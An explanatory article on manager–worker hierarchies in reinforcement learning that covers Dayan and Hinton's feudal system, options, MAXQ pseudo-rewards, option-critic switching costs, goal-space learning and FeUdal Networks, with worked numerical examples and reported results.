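# Manager–worker hierarchies in reinforcement learning: setting, rewarding and checking subgoals

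## The basic scheme: managers, workers and subgoals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into at least two learned parts. The higher-level part, the manager, picks an intermediate target, or subgoal, every so often. The lower-level part, the worker, takes the individual actions and earns a separate reward for reaching the subgoal. In a walking robot, for example, the manager might choose a point across the room while the worker sets the forces at the joints. "Manager" and "worker" are metaphors for functions fitted to data, and the worker "obeys" when the state the manager chose comes about.

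Researchers proposed such systems in the early 1990s, mainly because ordinary reinforcement learning does badly on long tasks in which reward is rare. But the split makes the worker's reward a stand-in for the reward of the whole task, so a worker can collect all of its reward without advancing the task, and a manager can set subgoals that do not help. These problems come up at almost every later design decision.

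### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A small example, adapted from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), introduces the terms. Five squares form a column. The agent starts on one of the three inner squares and can move up or down. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom square, with a reward of 1 at the bottom and 0 at the top.

The *state* is the agent's situation, here the square it is on. An *action* is a choice available to it, here up or down. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy here is to go down from every square. The *reward* is the number that the environment returns after each action. Here it is 1 for entering the bottom square and 0 otherwise. In a hierarchy this is called the task reward, to distinguish it from the subgoal reward that the worker gets for reaching the manager's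 targets.

The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. *Discounting* does this with a factor γ between 0 and 1, applied once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives fifteen steps later and 0.84 if it arrives seventeen steps later, so the agent does better by taking the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so "up" and "down" are equally good on the middle square of the column, because an agent that goes up can still turn round and get the same reward.

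The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the three inner squares have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, from bottom to top. A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. Going up from the middle square and then following the best policy has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. For going up from the middle square, it is 0.73 − 0.9 = −0.17, so the detour lowers the expected return by 0.17.

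Q-learning is a standard way to find Q-values without a model of the environment. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value at the next state. It therefore learns estimates from other estimates, which matters a good deal on long tasks.

### Why long tasks with rare rewards are hard

Suppose a task consists of a chain of states. In each state one of two actions is correct, a wrong action ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. Until the agent first reaches the end, it has no reward to show which action is better, so a learner with no special exploration strategy picks at random. It makes ten correct choices in a row about once in 1,024 episodes, and twenty about once in a million. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses this chain to show that the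 number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the chain's length, and compares it with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which is notorious among researchers for the same difficulty.

An agent that finds the reward once may still not learn to reach it reliably. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) measures discovery and reliable success separately on DeepSea, a benchmark built on a similar principle. At depth 12, A2C, a common algorithm, found the reward in all 15 runs and ended training with a success rate of 89 per cent. At depth 14 it still found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training was zero.

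Long tasks are hard to learn even when exploration is not an issue. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks, using fixed datasets of up to one billion recorded steps, after checking that the data's coverage was sufficient. All four methods failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving many cubes in sequence.

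They attribute this largely to small errors adding up, because each Q-value is trained against the next one along the route. To test the idea, they built a "combination lock" of between 256 and 4,096 states, in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They then compared one-step Q-learning with a version that updates across 64 steps. The one-step learner got worse faster as the lock grew longer. Its Q-values were also much further from the true values, although both learners fitted their immediate training targets about equally well. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

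Acting at two time scales is meant to shorten the problem. If each subgoal stays in force for ten steps (the manager period), a task of a thousand steps becomes a hundred decisions for the manager, and the worker never has to look more than ten steps ahead. In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) expect three benefits: the agent can explore through sustained movements instead of jittering from step to step, trace an outcome back to a few large decisions, and reuse skills from one task in another.

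It is less clear how much of this happens in practice. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to separate the benefits on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. In one experiment, they trained a flat policy, meaning one with no hierarchy, on experience collected by a hierarchical agent. If hierarchy made learning easier, the flat policy should have done worse. It stayed competitive on three of the four tasks, provided that its updates summed rewards over several steps. They concluded that most of the gain came from better exploration, and found that flat agents performed similarly when given exploration methods borrowed from hierarchies.

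Park and colleagues used datasets that removed the need for exploration, so exploration cannot explain the gains they found from hierarchy. Splitting a policy into a part that proposes subgoals and a part that reaches them still improved results substantially on some tasks, and on the cube task it was hard to score above zero without such a split. The two findings are compatible because Park and colleagues' tasks were chosen for being long and complex, and Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tasks they studied. None of the methods that Park and colleagues tried, hierarchical or not, mastered all four tasks.

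When the agent can observe the full state, some flat policy always does at least as well as the best hierarchical one. Hierarchy can therefore help the agent find a decent policy faster, but it can't improve on the best flat policy. Klissarov and colleagues add that a decomposition that fits the problem badly can slow learning or leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have found without one.

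### Dayan and Hinton's feudal system

The manager–worker vocabulary goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992, usually cited as 1993). The paper models control on a feudal estate, where each lord has absolute power over those directly below and answers to the one directly above. The test problem is a maze on a square grid, with a U-shaped barrier and a goal whose position the agent does not know at the start.

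The hierarchy comes from dividing the maze into regions. At the top level, the whole maze is one region. At the next level it is split into quarters, and each quarter is split into four again, down to single squares. An 8×8 maze needs three rounds of splitting, and a 32×32 maze needs five. Every region has a manager, which sets tasks for the managers of the four smaller regions inside it and rewards them. Managers at the levels between the top and the bottom are therefore also workers for the level above. Dayan and Hinton describe the division into quarters as fairly arbitrary, but they expected poor performance if a region did not form one connected area.

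There are five possible commands. Four are the compass directions and mean "move to the neighbouring region on that side". The fifth, written \*, means "search for the goal inside the current region". Only \* is possible at the top level, because there are no neighbouring regions. At the bottom level, only the four moves are possible, because the agent cannot search within a single square.

Each manager keeps a table of Q-values for the commands it can give, indexed by the agent's location, at the level of detail just below the manager's own, and by the command the manager has received from above. For example, if the agent is in one quarter of the maze and the top level has ordered a move south, the manager of that quarter compares the Q-values of its possible commands, which estimate the length of the path to either of the two smaller regions just across the southern border. It picks a command,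 which the next level down uses as part of the index to its own Q-values.

At each step, every level, starting from the top, picks a command at random, favouring those with better Q-values, and the lowest level's choice moves the agent by one square. At most levels nothing more happens, because the agent is still in the same region. If the move takes the agent into a new region at some level, the system updates the Q-value at that level according to the length of the path taken. A manager gets control back only when the agent changes region at the manager's scale, so the manager period varies from one command to the next. A time-out ends commands that cannot succeed, such as an order to search for the goal in the wrong quarter.

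The system updates a manager's Q-values only if all the levels below did what they were told. Dayan and Hinton write that super-managers should learn only from the "honest labour" of their sub-managers. Without this rule, if a manager ordered "east" and the agent mistakenly went south into a good position, the manager would credit "east". With the rule, the Q-values reflect what each command achieves when the worker carries it out, but the system discards a lot of experience early on, when workers seldom carry out commands.

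### Reward hiding and information hiding

The system depends on two principles. Under the first, *reward hiding*, a manager must reward its worker for doing what the manager asked, even if this doesn't satisfy the command the manager received from its own manager.

The rule also denies a reward to a worker that disobeys its manager but achieves what the manager was told to achieve. Suppose that the top level has ordered the agent south, and that the manager of the current quarter sends its worker west first, because its Q-values so far favour a crossing further along. The worker goes south instead and crosses the border immediately. This fulfils the command the manager received, but the worker gets nothing because it was told to go west. If it had gone west and ended up behind the barrier, it would have earned its full reward. Because of the condition on updates, the lucky crossing does not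 improve the Q-values at higher levels either.

The worker is rewarded for obeying the manager even when this doesn't help with the task, and goes unrewarded for disobeying even when that would help. This lets it learn to carry out commands while the manager is still issuing the wrong ones. Dayan and Hinton point out that low-level managers can become quite competent before the system has reached the top-level goal even once. This addresses the problem of rare rewards, since subgoal rewards arrive from the beginning and only the top level has to wait for the task reward.

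The drawback of rewarding the worker only for reaching subgoals is that the manager alone is responsible for the task. A worker can reach every subgoal it is given even if the subgoals are bad, and it has no incentive to take a better route if it finds one. For reasons like these, some later designs relax the rule. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for example, rewards the worker with a weighted sum of the task reward and the subgoal reward.

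The rule also assumes that someone can tell whether the worker obeyed. This is easy in the maze, where the agent either entered the region to the west or did not. A 1996 survey with the same title as Murphy's, *Reinforcement Learning*, states the assumption explicitly, with the designer fixing the set of commands and the reward function for each before learning starts. Dayan and Hinton suggested that managers could instead record state changes they had experienced and use those as goals, as long as they rewarded them consistently.

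The second principle, *information hiding*, limits the information available at each level. A manager observes the state of the system only at the level of detail at which it makes its own choices. A worker has no access to the command its manager received, and a manager has no access to the commands its worker gave to get the job done. A manager still needs to be able to determine when the tasks it sets count as done, and it needs some measure of the cost of completing them.

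The point of hiding information is to keep every table small. In a 32×32 maze, the top manager has to tell apart four quarters instead of 1,024 squares. Dayan and Hinton admit that a worker who knew the command from two levels up could sometimes save time by bypassing its manager. But if every worker had all such information, each would face a state space as large as the whole problem, and the hierarchy would have no purpose.

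### What happened in the maze

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with standard one-step Q-learning on a 32×32 maze. As learning went on, they measured the average number of steps to the goal over all possible test positions. Then they moved the goal and let both systems continue.

On the first task, the feudal system initially learned more slowly than the flat learner. Many of its low-level actions were wasted because they did not carry out the higher levels' commands, and it also had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. It later overtook the flat learner and improved much more quickly. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to the way it explores. Once the upper levels favour a particular part of the maze, a single large-scale command takes the agent there without a detailed search of everything in between. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal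 system overtook the flat learner earlier as the task became more complex.

The pattern was similar after the goal moved. The feudal system was slow to stop searching in the old place, but then explored efficiently because its low-level Q-values already encoded how to get around. Standard Q-learning had learned only how to reach one square. The feudal system could also carry out large moves that it had not used to reach the original goal.

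Learning began at the lowest level because, under the update rule, a manager learns nothing until its workers can carry out its commands. Later, the upper levels learned to give good commands, and improvement also spread from the top down, helped by the small number of states at the coarse levels.

The result needs some caution. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters, and their baseline, one-step Q-learning, looks weak in hindsight. It suffered most on Park and colleagues' combination lock, and Nachum and colleagues found that flat agents with multi-step updates and better exploration recover most of what hierarchy gains. The maze shows that a feudal system can learn and why it explores well, but not how it would compare with a stronger flat learner.

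### The weaknesses its designers saw

The trained system learned some moves that were plainly wrong. At one square near the barrier, it preferred to go north although south was better. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to how the task is divided into regions. Each manager looks for the best way to carry out its command within its regions, but the borders of those regions may not suit the route. More training may not remove such errors, because every level may already be doing its own job well.

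The scheme also wastes effort, because every worker has to learn to satisfy all the commands its manager could give, including those that are never useful for the task. In a maze with a fixed goal, for example, learning to cross each region in all four directions is mostly unnecessary. Dayan and Hinton call the method very inefficient for some tasks. They expected it to be worthwhile when tasks change, which fits what happened when they moved the goal.

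Dayan and Hinton's most serious worry was that the coarse states might violate the Markov property. Q-learning relies on this property, which requires the current state and action to contain everything relevant to what happens next. A whole quarter of the maze may not meet this requirement, even though a single square does. If a barrier runs through the quarter, "go south" may take a few steps from one side of it and be impossible from the other, but the manager treats both situations as the same state. No Q-value for that state can be right for both. Dayan and Hinton accept that this can make a problem insoluble for the hierarchy, even though a flat learner could solve it. They suggest combining the feudal system with a method by Moore and Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to a finer resolution where needed.

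## Choosing what the manager hands down: skills, subtasks or goals

In the feudal maze, Dayan and Hinton fixed the manager's five commands in advance. Later designs differ in what a command contains. The manager can pick an *option*, a complete skill with its own rule for stopping. It can call a named subtask, where the designer has specified when the subtask ends and how good each ending is. Or it can set a goal, such as a pair of coordinates, for one all-purpose worker to reach. The choice affects how much the designer has to specify and how easily the worker can satisfy a command without helping with the overall task.

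### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three components:

- The *initiation set* contains the states in which the manager may choose the option.
- The *policy* selects actions while the option is running.
- The *termination condition*, written β, gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

In their example, an option for opening a door is available only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. When an option ends, the manager chooses again. An ordinary action also fits the definition, as an option that always ends after one step, so a manager can choose from both single actions and longer options.

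Because options last for different lengths of time, Q-learning needs a small change. Suppose that the manager starts option o in state s, and that the option ends k steps later in state s′. The update is then:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the discounted sum of the rewards collected while the option runs, the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The new exponent k discounts the value of the state where the option ends once for each step the option lasted.

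Sutton and colleagues tried this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room had two ready-made options, one for walking to each exit. When the goal was in a hallway, a planning algorithm using these options had the best policy for every square after two sweeps through the states. With single-step actions, two sweeps gave correct values only within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options were less useful because they stop only at hallways. A learner with only these options still reached the goal sooner at first, but ended up with worse results than learners that could also take single steps.

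The update rule converges to the best policy that the given options allow, so a poor set of options limits the result. Adding all the single-step actions removes this limit, though Sutton and colleagues warn that using multi-step options indiscriminately can slow planning. They also let the manager interrupt an option whenever continuing has a lower expected return than choosing again.

The definition allows an option's policy to come from any source, so a designer can write it by hand or train it with a subgoal reward. To train the hallway options, Sutton and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to ending in the intended hallway and 0 to ending anywhere else outside the room. The agent moved at random, and the algorithm learned all eight options from the same experience.

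### Named subtasks and pseudo-rewards

With named subtasks, the designer describes the outcome and leaves the behaviour to the learning algorithm. The best-known version is MAXQ, which Dietterich (2000) presents in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. For each subtask, the designer specifies when it ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a *pseudo-reward* for each possible end state.

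His main example is a taxi on a 5×5 grid, which has to collect a passenger at one of four marked locations and deliver them to another. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The whole task uses two subtasks, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate.

MAXQ splits the value of each choice into two parts. The Q-value of carrying out subtask a as part of task i is:

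Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward expected during the subtask, and C is the reward expected from then until task i is complete. Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger. Get takes two actions, one to move and one to pick up, so V is −2. The delivery takes another eight actions and earns 20, so C is 12, and the total is 10.

The worker for a subtask maximises the task reward earned during the subtask plus the pseudo-reward at the end. Because the designer made up the pseudo-reward, the algorithm stores two sets of completion values. The worker uses the set that includes pseudo-rewards to make its own decisions, and the parent task uses the set that excludes them.

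The main benefit of this separation is that each subtask can leave out the parts of the state that are irrelevant to it. Navigate, for example, works the same way whether or not the passenger is in the taxi. Without such simplifications, MAXQ would have to store 14,000 values for the taxi problem, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning. In another of Dietterich's test problems, MAXQ without these simplifications learned much more slowly than flat Q-learning, but with them it learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning.

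Dietterich usually gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to the endings he wanted and a large penalty, such as −100, to all others. He found it easy to get the list of wanted endings wrong. In one example, two doors connect two rooms, and a robot starting in the left room has to reach a target in the right one. Suppose the subtask for the right room succeeds if the robot either reaches the target or leaves the room. A door is nearer than the target from most squares, so the worker leaves. The manager then sends the robot out of the left room again, and it keeps moving between the rooms without ever reaching the target, even though both subtasks succeed every time. Counting only the target as a success fixes this.

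A similar error can occur in a maze of halls and intersections. If reaching any intersection counts as finishing a hall, the worker learns to step back into the intersection it just left, because that is the easiest way to finish. Dietterich had to specify that the worker must leave the hall at the intended intersection.

### One worker for any goal

Navigate takes the target location as a parameter, so the designer defines it once for all four locations. Free-form goals extend this idea by giving a single policy both the current state s and a goal g, from which it computes a probability π(a | s, g) for each action. The manager chooses g. If goals are positions, the same subgoal reward formula can cover every goal the manager could choose, such as 1 when the agent comes within a set distance of g and 0 otherwise.

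*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes a deep-learning system of this type by Kulkarni and colleagues. The worker receives descriptions of subgoals and learns from subgoal reward, while the manager learns from task reward.

This arrangement helps little with a table, because each goal still needs its own entries. In the taxi problem, Navigate alone would need 8,000 values for its four targets. A neural network uses the same parameters for all goals, so training on one goal also changes what the worker does for similar goals, including some the manager has never set. This helps when similar goals call for similar actions, but two nearby points on opposite sides of a wall may need quite different routes.

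The worker can also learn about several goals from the same experience. If it passes through the hall on its way to the kitchen, its path also shows how to reach the hall. Dietterich describes an early method of this kind by Kaelbling (1993), in which each action updates the values for every subtask that could have used it.

### When each form suits

Options suit a task for which a few good skills already exist, or one where the manager should specify a course of action or an amount of effort. An option can stop after a set number of moves, whatever has happened, but a MAXQ subtask can stop only when the state of the world meets some condition. Dietterich could therefore only approximate another system's manoeuvre of one step back and five steps sideways when he tried to copy it in MAXQ. However, a ready-made skill can be too rigid. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a door sticks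 and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A fixed door-opening skill may fail, although a policy that chose each movement separately could open it.

Named subtasks suit a designer who understands how the task divides up and wants to reuse the parts. But the designer has to judge how desirable each possible ending of a subtask is.

Free-form goals are more practical when there are too many useful targets to list, as with the positions of a robot arm. But the manager then has to search a much larger set of commands, many of them useless or impossible to carry out. If the system also learns its goal space, that space can collapse until different goals no longer mean different things.

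The three forms overlap. A MAXQ subtask with a trained policy is an option whose termination probability is always 0 or 1, and a worker that accepts any goal amounts to a large family of options.

### Why the best worker can give a poor result

The worker's best solution to a subtask may be bad for the whole task, even when the subtask contains no obvious mistake. In an example adapted from Dietterich's two rooms, a manager tells a worker to leave a room, and each step gives a reward of −1. The left door is 3 steps from the worker and 12 from the target, while the right door is 5 steps from the worker and 4 from the target. Both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0. The worker goes left, because a total of −3 is better than −5, and the whole journey takes 15 steps instead of 9.

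This solution is *recursively optimal* because each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. It is not *hierarchically optimal*, which would require the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. The hierarchy also allows the worker to leave by the right door, so the problem is the worker's reward, and more training won't fix it.

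A penalty greater than 2 on the left door corrects the choice. With a penalty of 3, the worker loses 6 by going left and 5 by going right. But the penalty needed depends on the starting point. If the worker starts 1 step from the left door and 7 from the right, the full journey takes 13 steps through the left door and 11 through the right, and the penalty has to be greater than 6. Pseudo-rewards of −12 for the left door and −4 for the right would give the correct choice from every square, because the worker's total would then include the rest of the journey.

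To set those numbers, the designer must know how far each door is from the target, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich's usual penalty of −100 doesn't help, because both doors are acceptable ways to leave the room. He describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them from the values the system learns. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than a flat learner.

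Correct exit values also make the subtask harder to reuse. Suppose the target moves, so that it is now 4 steps from the left door and 12 from the right. With the old values, the worker still goes right and takes 17 steps instead of 7. With a pseudo-reward of 0 on both doors, it would have gone left. To choose correctly for both target positions, the worker needs to know where the target is, so the subtask can no longer ignore the rest of the problem.

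Dietterich sees a direct trade-off between finding the best policy the hierarchy permits and reusing subtask solutions. Some methods find that policy, called hierarchically optimal, but they let information about the larger task into every subtask, so they generally cannot reuse a subtask's solution in different contexts. MAXQ allows reuse, but its policies can be much worse than the hierarchically optimal one.

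The manager can avoid the problem in this example by giving a narrower command. If "leave by the left door" and "leave by the right door" are separate subtasks, the manager can compare 15 steps with 9 and choose correctly. Dietterich notes that the difficulty doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state. This favors precise goals, although they give the manager more commands to learn about. A goal that fixes only a robot's position still allows more than one end state, since the robot could arrive at speed or with an empty battery.

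### Learning options from the task reward

In Bacon and colleagues' option-critic architecture, the designer chooses only the number of options. The system learns each option's policy and termination condition together with the manager's choices, all from the task reward. It uses no pseudo-rewards, so there is no subgoal reward that a worker could collect without helping with the task.

A part of the system called the critic estimates returns, and two rules use its estimates. The first adjusts each option's policy so that it more often takes actions with a high expected return for the whole task, including whatever happens after the option ends. The second adjusts the termination condition according to the advantage of the current option:

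A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Q(s, o) is the expected return from continuing with option o, and V(s) is the expected return from letting the manager choose again. The rule lowers the probability that the option ends in a state where the advantage, Q(s, o) − V(s), is positive, and raises it where the advantage is negative. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the same method to neural networks that select among several specialised subnetworks.

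Bacon and colleagues tested the system in the four rooms, with a goal that moved after 1,000 episodes. On average over 350 runs, it recovered from the move faster than two flat learners. The options tended to end near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as important. With eight options, the system beat the published results of the original deep Q-network, an early flat learner, on three of four Atari games. When it had only two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one came to specialise in moving up and the other in moving down.

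### How learned options degenerate

Some flat policy can always do at least as well as a hierarchy, so the task reward does not specifically favor keeping the hierarchy. The hierarchy's options can stop being useful as separate skills in two ways.

A single option can end up doing everything. If its policy works well in every state, the manager can choose it every time without losing any reward. The other options then get little practice and fall further behind, which leaves a flat policy with some unused parts.

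In the other, options switch at every step. If the manager always picks the option with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that value, and the current option's advantage cannot be above zero. The termination rule then does nothing to make options last longer, and it shortens the current option whenever another looks even slightly better. Eventually the manager is in effect choosing every action.

Bacon and colleagues saw options shrink in this way on the Atari games. They added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination rule so that an option would continue if its value was close to that of the best option.

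### Charging for each switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justify this correction by arguing that good options help an agent with limited computing time, because it has to deliberate only when it chooses a new one. They therefore subtract a penalty η from the reward at every switch, which replaces A(s, o) with A(s, o) + η in the termination rule. If η is 0.02 and the best alternative is better by 0.01, the sum is still positive and the current option tends to continue. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes the penalty as the margin by which another option must be better before it replaces the current one.

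Without the cost, the average probability of an option ending at each step quickly rose to 100 per cent on the four Atari games that Harb and colleagues tested. Adding the cost lowered this probability, so options lasted longer, and higher costs generally lengthened them further. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, options ended mainly at intersections, where the agent has to choose a direction.

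The effect on scores was less regular. Harb and colleagues tried nine settings, some counting only the cost of the next switch and others also counting the costs of later switches. These are some of the final scores:

| Setting | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Next switch only, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Next switch only, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
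| Later switches too, η = 0.01 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| Later switches too, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

Penalizing only the next switch, with η = 0.02, gave the best result on every game except Asterix. But raising η to 0.03 cut the Hero score by a third, and one of the other settings did worse than no penalty on three games. The results table gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

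Designers also can't assume that a value of η that works well on one task will work on another. Harb and colleagues point out that the effect depends on the size of the cost relative to the game's rewards, so games with many high rewards need a higher cost. They justify the cost by the computing time it saves, but their experiments measured scores and the length of options, not computing time.

A switching cost also doesn't stop one option from taking over, because it affects how long options last without requiring them to do different things. A high η may even encourage this, since an option that never ends never incurs the cost. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) keeps option-critic's method for training policies but replaces the objective for learning when options should end.

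Bacon and colleagues name another limitation that the switching cost does not fix. Their system assumes that every option is available in every state, so it learns an option's policy and when the option should end, but not where it makes sense to start it.

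## Choosing the space in which goals are stated

Option-critic trains skills without stating goals. A manager that states goals needs a goal space, which determines which goals it can set and how the system checks whether the worker has reached them. In most designs, a function φ maps each state s to a point in the goal space. The manager chooses a point g, and the worker receives more reward the closer φ(s) gets to g. If φ maps two states to the same point, the manager cannot direct the worker to one rather than the other.

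### Coordinates, raw states or a learned space

The designer can pick the goal space by hand, as in the system by Kulkarni and colleagues, which needed a list of candidate goals in advance. Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, instead use unsupervised learning and outlier detection to look for candidates in the agent's recent experience. They use a version of the four-rooms grid in which the agent has to find a key and take it to a car, and they suggest the doorways, the key and the car as goals.

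Hand-picked goals for robots are usually coordinates. The HIRO system, for example, uses the parts of the observation that describe position and leaves out velocities. This assumes that the designer knows which quantities matter and that the agent can observe them. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) found that HIRO did about as well as a system whose goals were the robot's x and y coordinates when the observation included those coordinates, but much worse when a small top-down image replaced them.

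It isn't always obvious which coordinates to use for stating goals. In one task, a four-legged robot has to push a block through a maze, and the reward depends mainly on where the block is. The goal space that a neural network learned for this task was more sensitive to the block's position than to the robot's.

Using the raw state as the goal space needs no such judgement and loses no information. But the manager then has to specify every detail of the target state, which for a camera-based agent means producing a whole image. *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that without compression the manager still has to explore a large space, so the hierarchy has no advantage over a flat policy.

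The third choice is a latent space, for which a neural network called the encoder learns φ. This avoids both problems if the encoder keeps what the task needs and drops the rest. Whether it does depends on how the designer trains it. One option is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Nachum and colleagues found that this worked badly outside their simplest tasks. They attribute this to the autoencoder having to reconstruct everything, including unimportant and highly variable details such as joint speeds. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes adding a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty, so that a state's encoding is no longer a single fixed point.

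### How joint training can go wrong

It may seem natural to train the encoder together with the two policies. Suppose that the manager wants the agent to reach state s\*, and sets the goal g = φ(s\*). After the agent moves to s′, the worker's reward is:

r = −‖φ(s′) − φ(s\*)‖

The worker can raise this reward by getting closer to s\*. But if the same training also adjusts φ to raise the reward, an easier solution is to map every state to the same point. The distance is then always zero, so the worker gets the highest possible reward whatever it does. Every goal is already met when the manager sets it, so the manager can no longer use goals to direct the worker.

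Goals can also lose their meaning without any such collapse. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to improve an objective. Because the goal is an input to the worker's network, a designer can let gradients from the worker's actions flow back through the goal into the manager. The manager then learns to output whatever numbers lead to better actions. The agent may perform well, but the numbers need not correspond to any state or change of state that the worker could reach. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* warns that such goals would be "just internal latent variables of the model".

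Both arguments concern what a training objective permits. They don't establish how often trained systems actually end up this way.

### FeUdal Networks step by step

Vezhnevets and colleagues designed FeUdal Networks so that the system could learn its own goal space and the goals would still mean something. At each time step, the system does the following:

1. A shared perception network turns the image on the screen into a set of features, which both the manager and the worker use.
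2. A further layer turns these features into s, the manager's latent state.
3. The manager's recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, outputs a vector. The system scales it to length 1, and the result is the goal g, a direction in the manager's latent space.
4. The system adds up the goals from the last ten steps and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, which gives a list of 16 numbers, w.
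5. The worker's own recurrent network outputs 16 numbers for each possible action. Multiplying these by the corresponding numbers in w and adding up the products gives the action's score. Higher scores mean higher probabilities.

The manager issues a new goal at every step, but each goal describes where the latent state should move over the next ten steps. Adding up recent goals makes the manager's influence change smoothly. The manager's memory has ten parts, and the system updates only one per step, so each part can hold information for longer.

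The goals are directions because the worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more easily than it can reach an arbitrary location. A direction can also be useful in many places, as with "swim up for air" in a submarine game. The worker gets a subgoal reward for moving in the chosen direction, in addition to the task reward.

The manager's update rule is:

∇g = (R − V) ∇cos(s′ − s, g)

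Here s′ is the latent state ten steps later, R is the return the agent received, V is the return the manager's critic predicted, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the goal was (1, 0) and the latent state moved by (3, 4), the cosine similarity is 0.6. The update turns the goal towards the direction the agent took, (0.6, 0.8), if the return was higher than predicted, and away from it if the return was lower.

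Dayan and Hinton's system discarded experience in which the worker did not follow the manager's goal. The manager in FeUdal Networks can learn from such experience because its update depends on where the agent actually went.

Vezhnevets and colleagues justify the rule by treating the manager and worker together as a single policy that chooses where the agent will be in ten steps. The standard formula for improving such a policy includes the probability of each possible movement given the goal. They assume that movements cluster around the goal's direction, with probability proportional to e^cos(s′ − s, g), and the formula then gives exactly the rule above. A worker that ignored its goals would violate this assumption, but the subgoal reward trains it to follow them.

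### The safeguards and what removing them did

Three features of the design keep the goals from losing their meaning:

- *No gradients pass from the worker to the manager.* The manager learns only from the task reward, so the worker's training cannot turn the goals into arbitrary signals.
- *The manager's update treats the latent states as fixed.* The cosine similarity in the update rule depends on the encoder as well as on the goal. Without this restriction, training could raise the similarity by changing the encoding until whatever the agent did lined up with the goal. Vezhnevets and colleagues say only that the restriction "avoids trivial solutions".
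- *The matrix that turns goals into w has no bias term.* A bias is a constant that a network adds regardless of its input. With one, the system could set the matrix to zero and let the constant take over, so that the worker ignored the manager. Without one, setting the matrix to zero makes every action's score zero, and the agent acts at random.

The last safeguard forces the worker's actions to depend on the goal, but it doesn't force the manager to vary the goal. If the manager always output the same direction, w would be constant, and the worker could do the whole task alone.

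To test the update rule, Vezhnevets and colleagues compared the full system with several variants on Atari games. In one, the manager learned from gradients passed back by the worker, with no subgoal reward. In another, the manager learned by an ordinary policy-gradient method that treated the goal as a continuous action. A third used absolute positions in the latent space as goals instead of directions. All three learned to some extent, but did significantly worse than the full system. Reducing the manager's horizon from ten steps to one also lowered performance, though by less.

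The learning curves reported by Vezhnevets and colleagues support the claim that the update rule improves scores. The experiment doesn't measure whether the goals lost their meaning. The variant with worker gradients also removed the subgoal reward, so it changed two things at once.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" examined the meaning of the goals separately, in Montezuma's Revenge. For each goal the manager set in the first room, it found the later state that best matched the goal's direction, then counted how often each state came up. Two of the few states that stood out were at roughly the same places, a ladder and a key, that Kulkarni and colleagues had picked by hand as subgoals. This is evidence that goals in the full system can correspond to useful places, though it comes from one room of one game.

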